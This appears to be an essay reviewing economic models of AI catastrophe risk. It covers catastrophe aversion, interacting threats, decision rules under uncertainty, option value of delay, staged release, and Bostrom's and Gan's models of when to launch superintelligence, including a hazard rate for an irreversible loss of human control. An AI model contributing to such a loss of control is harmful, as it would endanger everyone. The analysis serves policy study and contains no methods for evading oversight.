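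These studies are weak evidence about AI because most concerned fewer than 1,000 deaths and the wording of the questions strongly affected the answers. In one experiment on allocating a scarce medicine, people nearly always chose the option they considered fairer, so they may have been avoiding favouritism rather than expressing a view about large disasters. People also struggle to feel that 1,000 deaths are ten times as bad as 100. Japanese researchers who asked about nuclear accidents did find catastrophe aversion, and an AI disaster may seem more like a nuclear accident than a train crash.

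Some European regulators limit how often accidents of each size may occur, and these limits can reflect an aversion to catastrophe. Suppose a regulator tolerates a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that an AI system kills at least 100 people. If the permitted chance falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for a million deaths is 1 in 10 million. If it falls with the square of the number of deaths, the limit is 1 in 100 billion. Nobody could show that a frontier model met either limit. Rheinberger and Treich also complain that such limits lack a good theoretical basis.

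A simpler reason to think that very large disasters are disproportionately bad is that they also harm the survivors. Sunstein compared a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people die with the certain death of 200. Both give 200 expected deaths, but Sunstein would prevent the larger disaster first, because losing two-thirds of the American population would do far more than a million times the damage of losing 200 people. The survivors would lose hospitals, farms and a working government. An analyst can count those losses directly, without giving each death more weight when many people die together.

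Extinction is the extreme case. Bostrom's simplest model of when to launch superintelligence is person-affecting, meaning it counts only the interests of people who already exist or will exist whatever is decided. If a successful launch would raise remaining life expectancy from 40 to 1,400 years, launching increases expected years of life even with a 97 percent chance that everyone dies. One reader objected that the model, like Jones's, does not distinguish this gamble from a launch certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years. Most people would find the second launch monstrous, yet it seems better than the gamble in one respect, since the survivors could have children and humanity would continue.

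Bostrom replied that the model shows only the conditions under which life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that the later, more complicated models include some of what it leaves out. He also argued that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing a technology to advance, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. These are good reasons to think the two cases differ, but they don't answer the reader's point about the future. Someone who gives even a little weight to later generations should accept less risk of extinction than the model suggests.

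### Several threats at once

Governments also have to worry about pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that most benefit-cost studies of global catastrophes still examine a single risk. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows how studying one risk in isolation can mislead.

In their example, two catastrophes are certain to happen unless society prevents them, and each would halve future consumption. Preventing either one costs 35 percent of consumption now and later. With γ = 2 and no discounting, welfare is −(1/C₀ + 1/C₁), where C₀ is consumption now and C₁ is consumption later.

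| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

People facing two possible catastrophes would give up as much as 40 percent of their consumption to prevent either one while the other remained, and preventing each costs 35 percent. It is better to prevent just one, because paying for that leaves people poorer, and they would then give up only 33 percent of what they have left to prevent the other. An analyst who studied the catastrophes separately would miss this effect and recommend preventing both.

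A second threat can also make it worthwhile to prevent the first. If only one of these catastrophes existed, people would pay at most 33 percent to prevent it, less than the cost. The other catastrophe would make them poorer later, when each remaining dollar would be worth more, so they would pay up to 40 percent. Martin and Pindyck find that this happens when γ is above 1. They also give a case with three catastrophes in which the best policy is to prevent the two lesser ones and leave the most serious, so dealing with threats in order of severity can fail too.

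These interactions are negligible for a 90-day delay that costs a fraction of a percent of national income, so ordinary benefit-cost analysis is good enough. They could matter for a permanent ban on advanced AI, or for many smaller measures whose costs add up.

Other threats can reduce the benefit of averting a catastrophe that kills people, though they can increase it when the catastrophe makes people poorer. Suppose AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction and other dangers have an independent 20 percent chance. Removing the AI risk raises humanity's chance of survival from 72 to 80 percent, a gain of eight percentage points instead of the ten if AI were the only danger. The threats may also be connected. If an AI model would help to stop pandemics, an analysis of the AI risk alone will omit some of the harm from holding the model back.

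### Choosing without reliable probabilities

All these calculations require probabilities, and AI experts' estimates of those probabilities differ by factors of 100 or more. Some people therefore prefer decision rules that rely less on probabilities.

Suppose that releasing a model now could cause a $10 trillion catastrophe, and that expert estimates of the probability range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Delaying the release would cost $20 billion. In one version of the example, the delay eliminates the danger. In the other, it only halves the danger, because a rival might cause the same catastrophe in the meantime. The table compares the loss from release with the loss from delay under each rule.

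| Rule | If delay removes the danger | If delay halves the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, using 1 in 1,000 | Release ($10 billion against $20 billion) | Release ($10 billion against $25 billion) |
| Expected value, averaging the two extremes | Delay ($50.5 billion against $20 billion) | Delay ($50.5 billion against $45.3 billion) |
| Ambiguity aversion, using the highest chance | Delay ($100 billion against $20 billion) | Delay ($100 billion against $70 billion) |
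| Maximin | Delay ($10 trillion against $20 billion) | Release ($10 trillion against $10.02 trillion) |
| Strict precaution | Delay | Neither is allowed |

An expected-value analysis leads to different decisions depending on how the analyst combines the experts' estimates. If the highest and lowest estimates are equally likely to be right, the average chance is about 1 in 200, nearly all of it from the higher estimate. An analyst who uses expected value should use that average and not a figure from the middle of the range, such as 1 in 1,000. However, someone can then change the decision by asserting a higher probability with little evidence. At $10 million per life, even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would justify a $20 billion delay that removed it.

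Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. One common way to apply it is to judge each option by the least favourable probability in the plausible range. This protects against overconfidence, but it makes the result depend entirely on the most pessimistic expert's estimates, and it favours whichever option people have studied more. If nobody had studied the dangers of delay, experts might be able to say only that its chance of catastrophe was below 1 in 50. The rule would then recommend release as long as the highest plausible chance of catastrophe from release was under 1 in 50, even if delay were probably much safer.

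It is also unclear whether people want this rule. Rheinberger and Treich cite experiments in which people preferred unknown probabilities to known ones when the possible losses were unlikely. Weitzman argues that a separate aversion to ambiguity may be unnecessary, because ordinary expected utility already gives great weight to an unknown tail when the possible loss is open-ended.

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It doesn't use probabilities, so the choice is the same whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10 or 1 in a trillion. Someone who applied it to every decision would not cross the road to buy food unless the alternative was starvation. Benefits, however large, also don't affect the choice unless they improve the worst case.

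Sunstein considers maximin a bad rule for most regulation, but thinks it may make sense when regulators cannot assign probabilities, the worst case is catastrophic, and preventing it does not involve very high costs or the loss of very large gains. A $20 billion delay that removed a $10 trillion danger would probably qualify if experts could not agree even on a rough range for how likely the danger was. The case for delay would be much weaker if the model might also cure several major diseases.

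In its strict form, the precautionary principle bars an activity until its supporters show that it is safe. That would keep a frontier model off the market indefinitely, since no test can show that the chance of catastrophe is zero. Weitzman worries that even the dismal theorem, which he calls a "generalized precautionary principle", might freeze all progress if people took it too literally. In a weaker form, the principle requires only that governments not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. That is sensible, but it does not determine whether to delay a model or for how long.

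Maximin and strict precaution work worst when delay also carries a catastrophic risk. If a rival might cause the catastrophe while a careful developer waits, the worst outcome of delay is the same catastrophe plus the $20 billion cost of waiting. Release is then the maximin choice, even if delay would make the catastrophe a thousand times less likely. Strict precaution rules out both options, but the government has to choose one. Weitzman raises a similar difficulty about climate change, where proposed remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering may also have fat tails.

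Sunstein's conditions help here because they exclude cases where prevention is itself very costly. A regulator can reasonably use maximin for a short delay if no rival is close and the model is not urgently needed against some other disaster. If either is in doubt, the regulator has to estimate, even if only roughly, how likely a catastrophe is under each option.

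## Valuing the chance to learn before deploying

Estimates of how dangerous an AI system is can improve with time, because testers may find a flaw or a year of use may pass without an accident. When a decision can't be undone, waiting to learn more has option value. An analyst who compares only "deploy now" with "never deploy" misses this value.

Economists worked out how to value the chance to learn by studying decisions about land and roads. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that people could develop now or later but could not restore. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that analysts who replace an uncertain future with its average approve irreversible projects too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.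 Arrow and Fisher called the value this method leaves out quasi-option value, and it is the kind of option value that matters for deployment decisions. The OECD lists three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

### A decision in two periods

Suppose an AI system has a 90 percent chance of being safe, in which case it yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. Otherwise it causes an irreversible loss of 150. The analyst ignores discounting.

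Deploy now: 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 150 = 3

Wait one period, learn the truth, and deploy only if safe: 0.9 × 10 = 9

Waiting gives up an expected benefit of 9 in the first period but avoids an expected loss of 15, so it is better than deploying now by 6. An analyst who compared deploying now only with never deploying would see a gain of 3 and approve immediate deployment.

The option value in this example is 9, while the advantage of waiting over deploying now is 6. Someone who waited and learned nothing would expect to lose 6 by deploying late, so they would not deploy at all and would get zero. Learning raises the value of waiting from zero to 9. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) wrote *Quasi-Option Value* partly to clear up the confusion between option value and the advantage of waiting. The advantage of waiting can be negative, although option value never is. If the chance of harm were 3 percent,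 learning would still add 4.5 to the value of waiting, but deploying now would be better by 5.2. Waiting is the better choice in this example only if the chance of harm is above 6.25 percent.

The result also depends on how people learn. If they can learn the truth only by using the system, they learn nothing by waiting. Deploying now is then better, because it has a value of 3 and never deploying has a value of zero.

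Irreversibility matters just as much. If the developer can stop the harm at a loss of 20, deploying now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 16, compared with 9 from waiting. The two options have equal value when the loss is 90. A reliable way to stop the harm early would raise the value of the best choice from 9 to 16, so it is worth building if it costs less than 7.

Real tests also miss some harmful systems. If tests during the wait catch a harmful system with probability q and never flag a safe one, waiting is worth 15q − 6. That exceeds 3, the value of releasing at once, only if q is above 60 percent. A delay for tests that miss half of all harmful systems would therefore be worse than releasing at once.

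Inaction can also have irreversible effects. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, studied lakes that may never recover if pollution continues past some unknown point. A government that controls the pollution can relax the controls later, but one that does nothing may lose the fish permanently, so option value favours acting early. Similarly, if an AI system could help stop an epidemic, withholding it might eliminate more future choices than releasing it.

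Waiting can also be worthwhile for reasons unrelated to learning, for instance because the system becomes safer in the meantime. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* splits the broader option value that economists use for business investments into the value of new information and the value of postponement alone. An analyst who estimates both should keep them separate to avoid counting either one twice.

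### Learning as time passes

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extends the argument to a whole economy. In the model, each sector uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which every sector using it suffers damage and some cannot switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's quality, because a more capable AI does more harm when people misuse it. People learn about the danger only as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology, and each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come.

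In the simplest version, a sector should switch when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the sector's yearly output with the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. The yearly damage after a disaster is δ times Q_N. μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever come, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming, η is the chance that the sector gets stuck, and ρ is the discount rate. The left side is the extra output from switching this year. The right side is the expected loss from being stuck after a disaster this year, which is the old technology's output that the sector gives up plus the damage beyond what the new technology produces.

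As the new technology improves and μ falls, the least dangerous sectors switch first and the others follow, usually at an increasing pace. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 percent, a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive if there is one, half of the sectors get stuck, and damages range from one to five times output. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year and the discount rate is 4 percent. The last sector should switch after about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and after almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent.

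A better technology spreads more slowly because damage grows along with quality. A sector stuck with damages of five times its output has a net loss of four times its output every year. When the technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, the present value of that loss is 4/(0.04 − 0.026), or 286 years' worth of current output. At 3.8 percent, it is 4/(0.04 − 0.038), or 2,000 years' worth. Waiting forgoes only the extra output during the wait, because the technology keeps improving in the meantime.

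The size of that effect depends on the growth rate being very close to the discount rate. At higher discount rates, the same condition gives the opposite result. The table shows how many years pass before the last sector should switch.

| Discount rate | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 43 | 59 |
| 5% | 36 | 32 |
| 7% | 28 | 20 |

At a discount rate of 5 or 7 percent, the faster-growing technology should spread sooner, because it pulls ahead of the old one more quickly and the distant damage counts for less. At 3 percent, which like 7 percent is an official American rate, the model has no finite answer for a technology that grows by 3.8 percent. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth speeds up adoption in sectors where the damage is smaller than the output. Faster growth can therefore justify slower adoption only when the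 possible damage is large and the analyst gives the distant future a lot of weight.

The model also assumes that the technology improves on schedule even if nobody uses it. If use drives the improvement, as it may for self-driving cars, the model understates the downside of a delay.

For a short delay, the more useful lesson may be that people learn little just by waiting. With these numbers, six uneventful months lower the chance of a disaster from 20 to 19.6 percent. Anyone who proposes a six-month delay to learn more needs to say what tests will take place during it.

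### Learning through use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to the assumption that people can learn about a technology without using it. The model has two periods, and in each one a planner chooses what share of possible users get the system. If the system is harmful, the chance of finding out after the first period equals the share who used it, so releasing it to a tenth of possible users gives a 10 percent chance of discovering the harm, and releasing it to all of them makes discovery certain.

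Suppose full use brings a benefit of 10 per period, a harmful system also causes damage of 50 per period, and the second period counts for 95 percent as much as the first. The table shows the best share of users in the first period. (The manuscript's printed formulas contain slips, so these figures come from solving the model directly.)

| Chance that the system is harmful | Nobody can learn | Learning through use, adoption irreversible | Learning through use, adoption reversible |
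|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 15% | 100% | 72% | 100% |
| 22% | 0% | 44% | 100% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 35% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without learning, the planner deploys the system only if the chance of harm is below 20 percent, where the benefit equals the expected damage. If adoption is reversible, the limit rises to about 33 percent. At a 30 percent chance of harm, full use loses 5 on average in the first period, but the planner also learns whether to continue, which is worth 6.65.

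Irreversible adoption can lead the planner to deploy the system to fewer people or to more, depending on the chance of harm. At a 15 percent chance, the planner would have deployed it to everyone but now withholds it from some users, because they would be stuck with it if it proved harmful. At 22 percent, the planner would have deployed it to nobody but now allows some use to learn whether it is harmful.

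Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which evidence arrives without adoption, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume. Lab learning never gives the planner a reason to deploy sooner. It has no effect on first-period use if adoption is reversible, and if adoption is irreversible, it slows a planner who would otherwise have deployed.

How people learn about a given harm is a factual question. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company has to drill wells to find out how much is there. By contrast, biologists can study the medicinal uses of wild plants without anyone clearing the land. AI has harms of both kinds. Testers can check whether a model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen before anyone outside the company has access, but they can't find out in a laboratory how the model will change schools.

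Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity, and doesn't claim that the argument for speed covers extinction. That argument would be hard to extend to extinction, because the reversible case requires that the planner can still withdraw the system after the harm appears.

### A speed limit that follows the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and it cannot scale back down. Evidence about the danger arrives both as the company scales up and as time passes. The company knows at least as much as the regulator. It also wants to scale up at least as much as society would want it to, because it may bear too little of the harm or collect too much of the gain. The regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly how the company's interests differ from society's,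 so it looks for the rule that does best in the worst case.

The best rule is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own evidence. That path becomes the maximum, and the regulator updates it as evidence arrives. Below the limit, the company chooses its own pace and pays no tax. On average, society does at least as well as it would if the regulator ran the technology itself. No rule can guarantee more than that, since the company might know nothing the regulator doesn't.

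If the regulator lets the company choose freely below the limit, it can welcome a decision to go slower, because the company has less reason than society to hold back. Suppose the company is deciding whether to deploy the system from the first example for one period, and bears only half of the loss of 150. It will deploy if it thinks the chance of harm is below 11.8 percent, while society would want it to deploy only if the chance is below 6.25 percent. If the company holds back anyway, it must have seen evidence bad enough that society would want it to hold back too.

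Other rules can match this guarantee at the start. One such rule, from Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), is a fixed tax up to a hard quota. But a regulator may later want to abandon a rule it has announced. For example, a threatened penalty may no longer do any good once the company has scaled up, and a company that expects this can ignore the threat. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that both has the best guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it.

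The proof assumes that the company is the eager party, and a speed limit can't make a cautious company go faster. Someone must also measure how far a company has scaled up and enforce the limit, and Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say who should do this.

They think the 2023 open letter that asked for a pause of at least six months in training the strongest models was premature in hindsight. In their view, people have since learned a great deal from more powerful systems, which haven't caused significant harm. However, a good outcome is only weak evidence that the decision was right. In the first example, deploying immediately turns out well nine times in ten, yet waiting and learning is worth three times as much.

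### What a staged release can teach

A developer can also learn from a small release. Suppose again that the truth about the system in the first example shows only through use. The developer gives it to a tenth of the users in the first period and to everyone in the second if no harm appears. If harm is proportional to the number of users, and the small release is certain to reveal it, this plan is worth

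0.9 × (1 + 10) − 0.1 × 15 = 8.4

That is almost as good as the 9 from waiting when waiting reveals the truth, and much better than the 3 from deploying to everyone at once. But if the small release has only a 50 percent chance of exposing a harmful system, the plan is worth 1.65, less than a full release. The break-even chance is again 60 percent. Fisher and Hanemann argue more generally that the right amount of early development depends on how much of it people need in order to learn.

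A small trial can easily miss rare harms. If a chatbot contributes to a serious injury once per million users per month, a month-long trial with 100,000 users has only about a 10 percent chance of including even one case. Deployment to 100 million users would lead to about 100 cases every month.

A small release also limits the damage only if the damage grows with the number of users. That is roughly true of bad medical advice, but a single user might be enough to start a pandemic. If a harmful system would cause the full loss of 150 even with a tenth of the users, the plan is worth −5.1, which is worse than never releasing. Developers need to look for such harms before giving outsiders access.

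The ways of limiting a release therefore provide different evidence.

| Step | What it can show | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Dangerous abilities, common errors | How the public will use the system |
| Access for selected users | Errors in real work | Misuse, because criminals are not selected |
| Release to a small share of the public | Common errors and common misuse | Rare harms, effects on whole markets or schools |
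| Use only in low-risk sectors | Reliability in those sectors | Harms specific to the other sectors |

Acemoglu and Lensman call a rule of the last kind a regulatory sandbox, although the term more often means a trial under a regulator's supervision. Their sandbox lets sectors with low possible damages use the technology freely and makes the others wait until a set date. They prove that some rule of this form is always better than no regulation when companies bear only part of the damage. Unlike a uniform tax, it can also change the order in which sectors adopt the technology. For example, a social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation that damages democracy, so without a sandbox it could be one of the first to adopt AI even though it should wait longer than most.

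In their model, though, the dangerous sectors become safer to open because time passes, not because anyone learns about them from the sandbox. If people learn mainly through use, ten years of safe use in advertising would be weak evidence that AI could safely run a power grid, so a regulator would still need a separate trial for the grid.

Some harms appear only when a large part of society uses a system. Gans explains that laboratory results carry over well when a product works the same way outside the laboratory, as many drugs do, but less well when people change their behaviour in response. An AI tutor might at first make it easier to cheat on tests and discourage students, and later give them better ways to learn. A trial in one school would miss much of this, because universities and employers would not yet have changed what they expect of students. Economic Policy's *Learning about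 potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, gives misinformation and the replacement of workers as further examples.

In an article for Business & Finance, Gans recalls that Thomas Midgley's invention of Freon made modern refrigeration possible, but that such chemicals damaged the ozone layer. A trial with a few thousand refrigerators could not have revealed this damage, which came from worldwide use over decades. For harms like these, a developer or regulator can only expand use gradually and measure the effects at each stage. That is informative only if the harm shows up before the next expansion, and it protects people only if they can still stop using the system.

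## Choosing how long to wait for safety research

Researchers can use a delay to make a system safer, as well as to learn how dangerous it is. Each extra month then lowers the risk at launch, but it also prolongs the harms that the system would have ended and leaves people exposed to other dangers, such as pandemics and wars, that the system might have helped to prevent. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and old age, which superintelligence might be able to cure.

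In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes a person-affecting view and looks for the delay that maximizes the life expectancy of people alive today. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. A better surgeon may become available, but the patient may die first.

### Launching now or never

In Bostrom's simplest model, launching now is better than never launching as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. People have an average of 40 years left without the launch, and would live an average of 1,400 if their yearly chance of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent. If success added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. As with Jones's limits, neither figure shows that launching now is better than waiting.

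### How long to wait

Let m₀ be the yearly chance of death before the launch (1/40), m₁ the chance after it (1/1,400), p₀ the risk of a launch today, and r the rate at which research lowers that risk. If the risk falls 10 percent a year, r is −ln 0.9, or 0.105. The best wait in years is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this is negative.

Suppose the risk is 20 percent and falls 10 percent a year. At first, each year of waiting adds about 30.5 years to life expectancy, nearly all of it from the lower risk. It also takes away 28 years, because 2.5 percent of people die before the launch and miss their chance of a very long life. The gain shrinks as the risk falls, and after 8.1 months it no longer exceeds the loss.

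The table gives the best waiting time for other rates of progress, starting from the same 20 percent. The formula gives the risk at launch.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 20% |
| 10% | 8.1 months | 18.6% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.0% |
| 99% | 9.5 months | 0.5% |

Very slow safety progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little. If the risk falls by 1 percent a year, waiting a year adds less than four years to life expectancy but takes away 28. Very fast progress also favours an early launch, because researchers remove most of the danger within months. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best waiting time is longest, at about 3.3 years, when the risk falls by roughly a quarter each year.

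Longer waits are best only when the initial risk is high and progress is fairly slow. If the initial risk is 80 percent and falls 1 percent a year, the best wait is 14.3 years. If the risk is 95 percent and research cannot reduce it, launching at once is best under the formula, because a 5 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth 70 years on average, while not launching is worth 40 years.

Under this rule, a breakthrough in safety research might lead to an earlier launch without making it any safer. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls 10 percent a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. A discovery that halved the risk overnight would cut the wait to 2.8 years, but the risk at launch would be 18.6 percent either way.

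The exact launch date sometimes matters very little. In the 10 percent case, waiting 8.1 months adds less than one year to a life expectancy of 1,120 years, so launching at once or after 16 months would give almost the same result. In the 50 percent case, however, waiting 2.6 years adds about 150 years to life expectancy.

The formula also overstates how many people would die during a short wait. If everyone had a constant 1-in-40 annual chance of death, about 200 million of the world's 8 billion people would die in the first year. The real number is about 62 million (170,000 a day), or 0.8 percent, because most people alive today will die several decades from now. Using 0.8 percent instead of 2.5 percent raises the best wait from 8.1 months to about 11 years when the risk falls 10 percent a year, and from 2.6 years to 4.3 years when it falls 50 percent a year. The correct waits would be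 somewhat shorter, because today's population will die at a faster rate as it ages. Even so, much of the apparent urgency comes from assuming a constant death rate.

### Impatience and a better life

These calculations value a year of life a thousand years from now as much as a year of life today. At a discount rate of 3 percent, 1,400 more years are worth 33 years and 40 are worth 18. A successful launch then makes a life about 1.8 times as valuable instead of 35 times, and the launch-or-never limit drops from 97 to 44 percent. People with less to gain should accept less risk, so they should wait longer. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls 10 percent a year, the best wait rises from 8.1 months to 2.6 years. If it falls 50 percent a year, the best wait barely changes, because it ends before discounting has much effect.

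Discounting can have the opposite effect if superintelligence also makes life better. The table gives the best wait in years when the risk starts at 50 percent and falls 10 percent a year. (The 9.2 comes from Bostrom's formula and the other figures from the paper's tables.)

| Discount rate | Later life as good as now | Later life twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 | 9.2 |
| 1.5% | 10.4 | 7.7 |
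| 3% | 11.3 | 6.7 |
| 5% | 12.5 | 5.7 |

When later life is no better than life now, an impatient person loses nothing by waiting, because the years spent waiting are as good as the years that follow. Discounting only reduces the value of the later years. When later life is twice as good, each year of waiting postpones the improvement, which matters more to impatient people. If the risk falls 10 percent a year, a higher discount rate shortens the wait once later life is more than about 1.23 times as good as life now. If the risk falls only 1 percent a year, the threshold is about 3.4 times as good.

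Most people would also refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Bostrom accounts for this by valuing each extra year less the longer a life already is, using a mild curve from health economics. With a 3 percent discount rate, later life twice as good, and a 20 percent risk that falls 10 percent a year, this adjustment changes the best plan from launching immediately to waiting 1.1 years. A stronger dislike of such gambles would lengthen the wait.

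### A pause just before deployment

Safety research probably won't progress at a steady rate. Until general AI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which results will carry over. Once they have the finished system, they can test it, adjust it and use it to help with their research. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall" and expects it to fade as researchers solve the easier problems.

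In one of the paper's scenarios, general AI arrives in five years, and the risk falls 5 percent a year until then. It then falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for 3.6 months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the next five years, and 2 percent after that. The first 3.6 months cut the risk by 30 percent, as much as seven years of research at the earlier rate. The table shows how long developers should pause once they have the system, and how the answer changes if the death rate is different from that point on.

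| Risk today | Death rate unchanged | Death rate doubles | Death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | None | 3.6 months |
| 20% | 9.4 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 80% | 2.2 years | 1.3 years | 7.4 years |

Many of the pauses last 3.6 months or 1.3 years because progress slows at those points. Adding safety tests replaces the fixed pause with a rule based on the test results.

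If the planner can also speed up development, the best plan for a 20 percent risk is to build the system at once and then pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by 3.7 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice assumes that researchers would get the same windfall however quickly they reached general AI. If they lacked the methods and staff to study the system when it was built, the windfall would probably be smaller, and rushing would have left them less time to prepare.

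It also assumes that someone can make the pause happen. Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause is one where the leading company uses up its lead, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But Bostrom estimates that lead at a few months, so the leader could manage the 3.6-month pause at best. Governments could impose a longer pause, but Bostrom warns that they might exempt military projects, push the work into less careful countries, or let a temporary ban become permanent. If computers and algorithms kept improving during a ban, AI might also advance explosively when it ended. Bostrom therefore says that the models alone do not support any particular policy.

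### Shorter lives and better medicine

The short waits depend heavily on the assumption that people will live for 1,400 years. Bostrom argues that launching is worthwhile even if superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, but he is again comparing launching with never launching. If the timing formula uses 60 years instead of 1,400, the best wait at a 20 percent risk rises from 8.1 months to almost 11 years when the risk falls 10 percent a year, and from 2.6 years to 4.1 years when it falls 50 percent a year. Someone who doubts that AI will stop ageing therefore has good reason to wait much longer.

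Medicine might also advance without superintelligence. If it raised average remaining life from 40 years to 200, fewer people would die during the wait, and the best wait in the 10 percent case would be almost 16 years. Bostrom likewise says that if people became confident that medicine would soon cut age-related decline by 90 percent, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, since most people alive today could still expect to be alive then.

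Bostrom's main reply is that such a breakthrough is unlikely to arrive quickly, because new treatments must pass trials and reach the whole world. Weaker AI might even raise the death rate by making weapons easier to build. Another reply is that even a collapse in the death rate lengthens the pause only to 1.3 years at a 20 percent risk, as the last column of the table above shows. But that result depends on the windfall fading quickly and on a 3 percent discount rate. With a 1.5 percent discount rate, the best pause for an 80 percent risk rises from 7.4 to 22.2 years.

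### People who don't exist yet

These waits give no weight to later generations. A simpler model that Binder published in 2021, which Bostrom cites, weighs the risk of the launch against the background risk of extinction from everything else. Delay is worthwhile until the chance of a safe launch grows no faster, in proportion, than the yearly background risk. If that background risk is 0.1 percent a year (an illustrative figure) and safety research cuts the launch risk by 10 percent a year, humanity should launch when the launch risk reaches

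0.001/(0.001 + 0.105) = about 0.9 percent

Starting from 20 percent, that takes 29 years in Binder's model, compared with 8.1 months in Bostrom's. The wait is so much longer because Binder's model does not count ordinary deaths against waiting, since humanity carries on despite them. In Bostrom's model, a person who dies during the wait loses everything.

Future people can matter even if an analyst doesn't go that far. If humanity's survival is worth an extra 1,400 years for each person alive, on top of the 1,400 years they might live themselves, the best wait in the 10 percent case rises from 8.1 months to 6.3 years.

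In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim hope of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. The simplest version of the model requires at least a 3 percent chance of success, so it would not justify every such gamble. But it could justify one with a 90 percent risk of extinction, and few people would want their ancestors to have taken that risk.

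Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view is only one part of a plausible morality, and that philosophers often work out what a single view implies before combining it with others. He added that governments come closer to serving their existing citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. The reader answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The reader seems right, and the 6.3-year figure shows how much a limited concern for the future can change the result.

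People alive today also care about more than their own lifespans. Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since some people want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and others want an earlier one for their parents'. But this argument covers only relatives who are already alive. Many people also want humanity to continue, which favors a later launch, and no comparable wish favors an earlier one.

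In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that restricting the analysis to existing people lets Bostrom disown the conclusions while policymakers act on them. He also objects that the paper ignores consent, and thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch. Bostrom had answered a similar point in the online discussion by saying that a surgeon can set out the risks while the patient decides, and that one can study the consequences of a launch without settling who should choose it. This is a fair defence of the analysis, but it leaves Häggström's demand unanswered, because a company that launched superintelligence would be taking the risk for everyone, whereas a surgical patient consents to their own risk.

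### A ceiling on danger and a limit on delay

Bostrom's models treat the launch as a single event. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, instead models the pace at which a company builds stronger and stronger systems. The company divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models, and safety research. The period starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, and its monthly hazard is

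λ = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model, and speed is the rate at which F rises. The term h(F) is the danger of running a model of that capability for a month, and k(F) is the danger of each further step to a stronger model. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and raising it by 0.69 halves both dangers.

Slowing down does not reduce the risk by itself, because the company still takes the same steps, with the same danger from them, and spends longer running each model along the way. In Gan's scenario, a rule that cut capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power would delay the end of the period by 12 months. If safety research turned out to be useless, the rule would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

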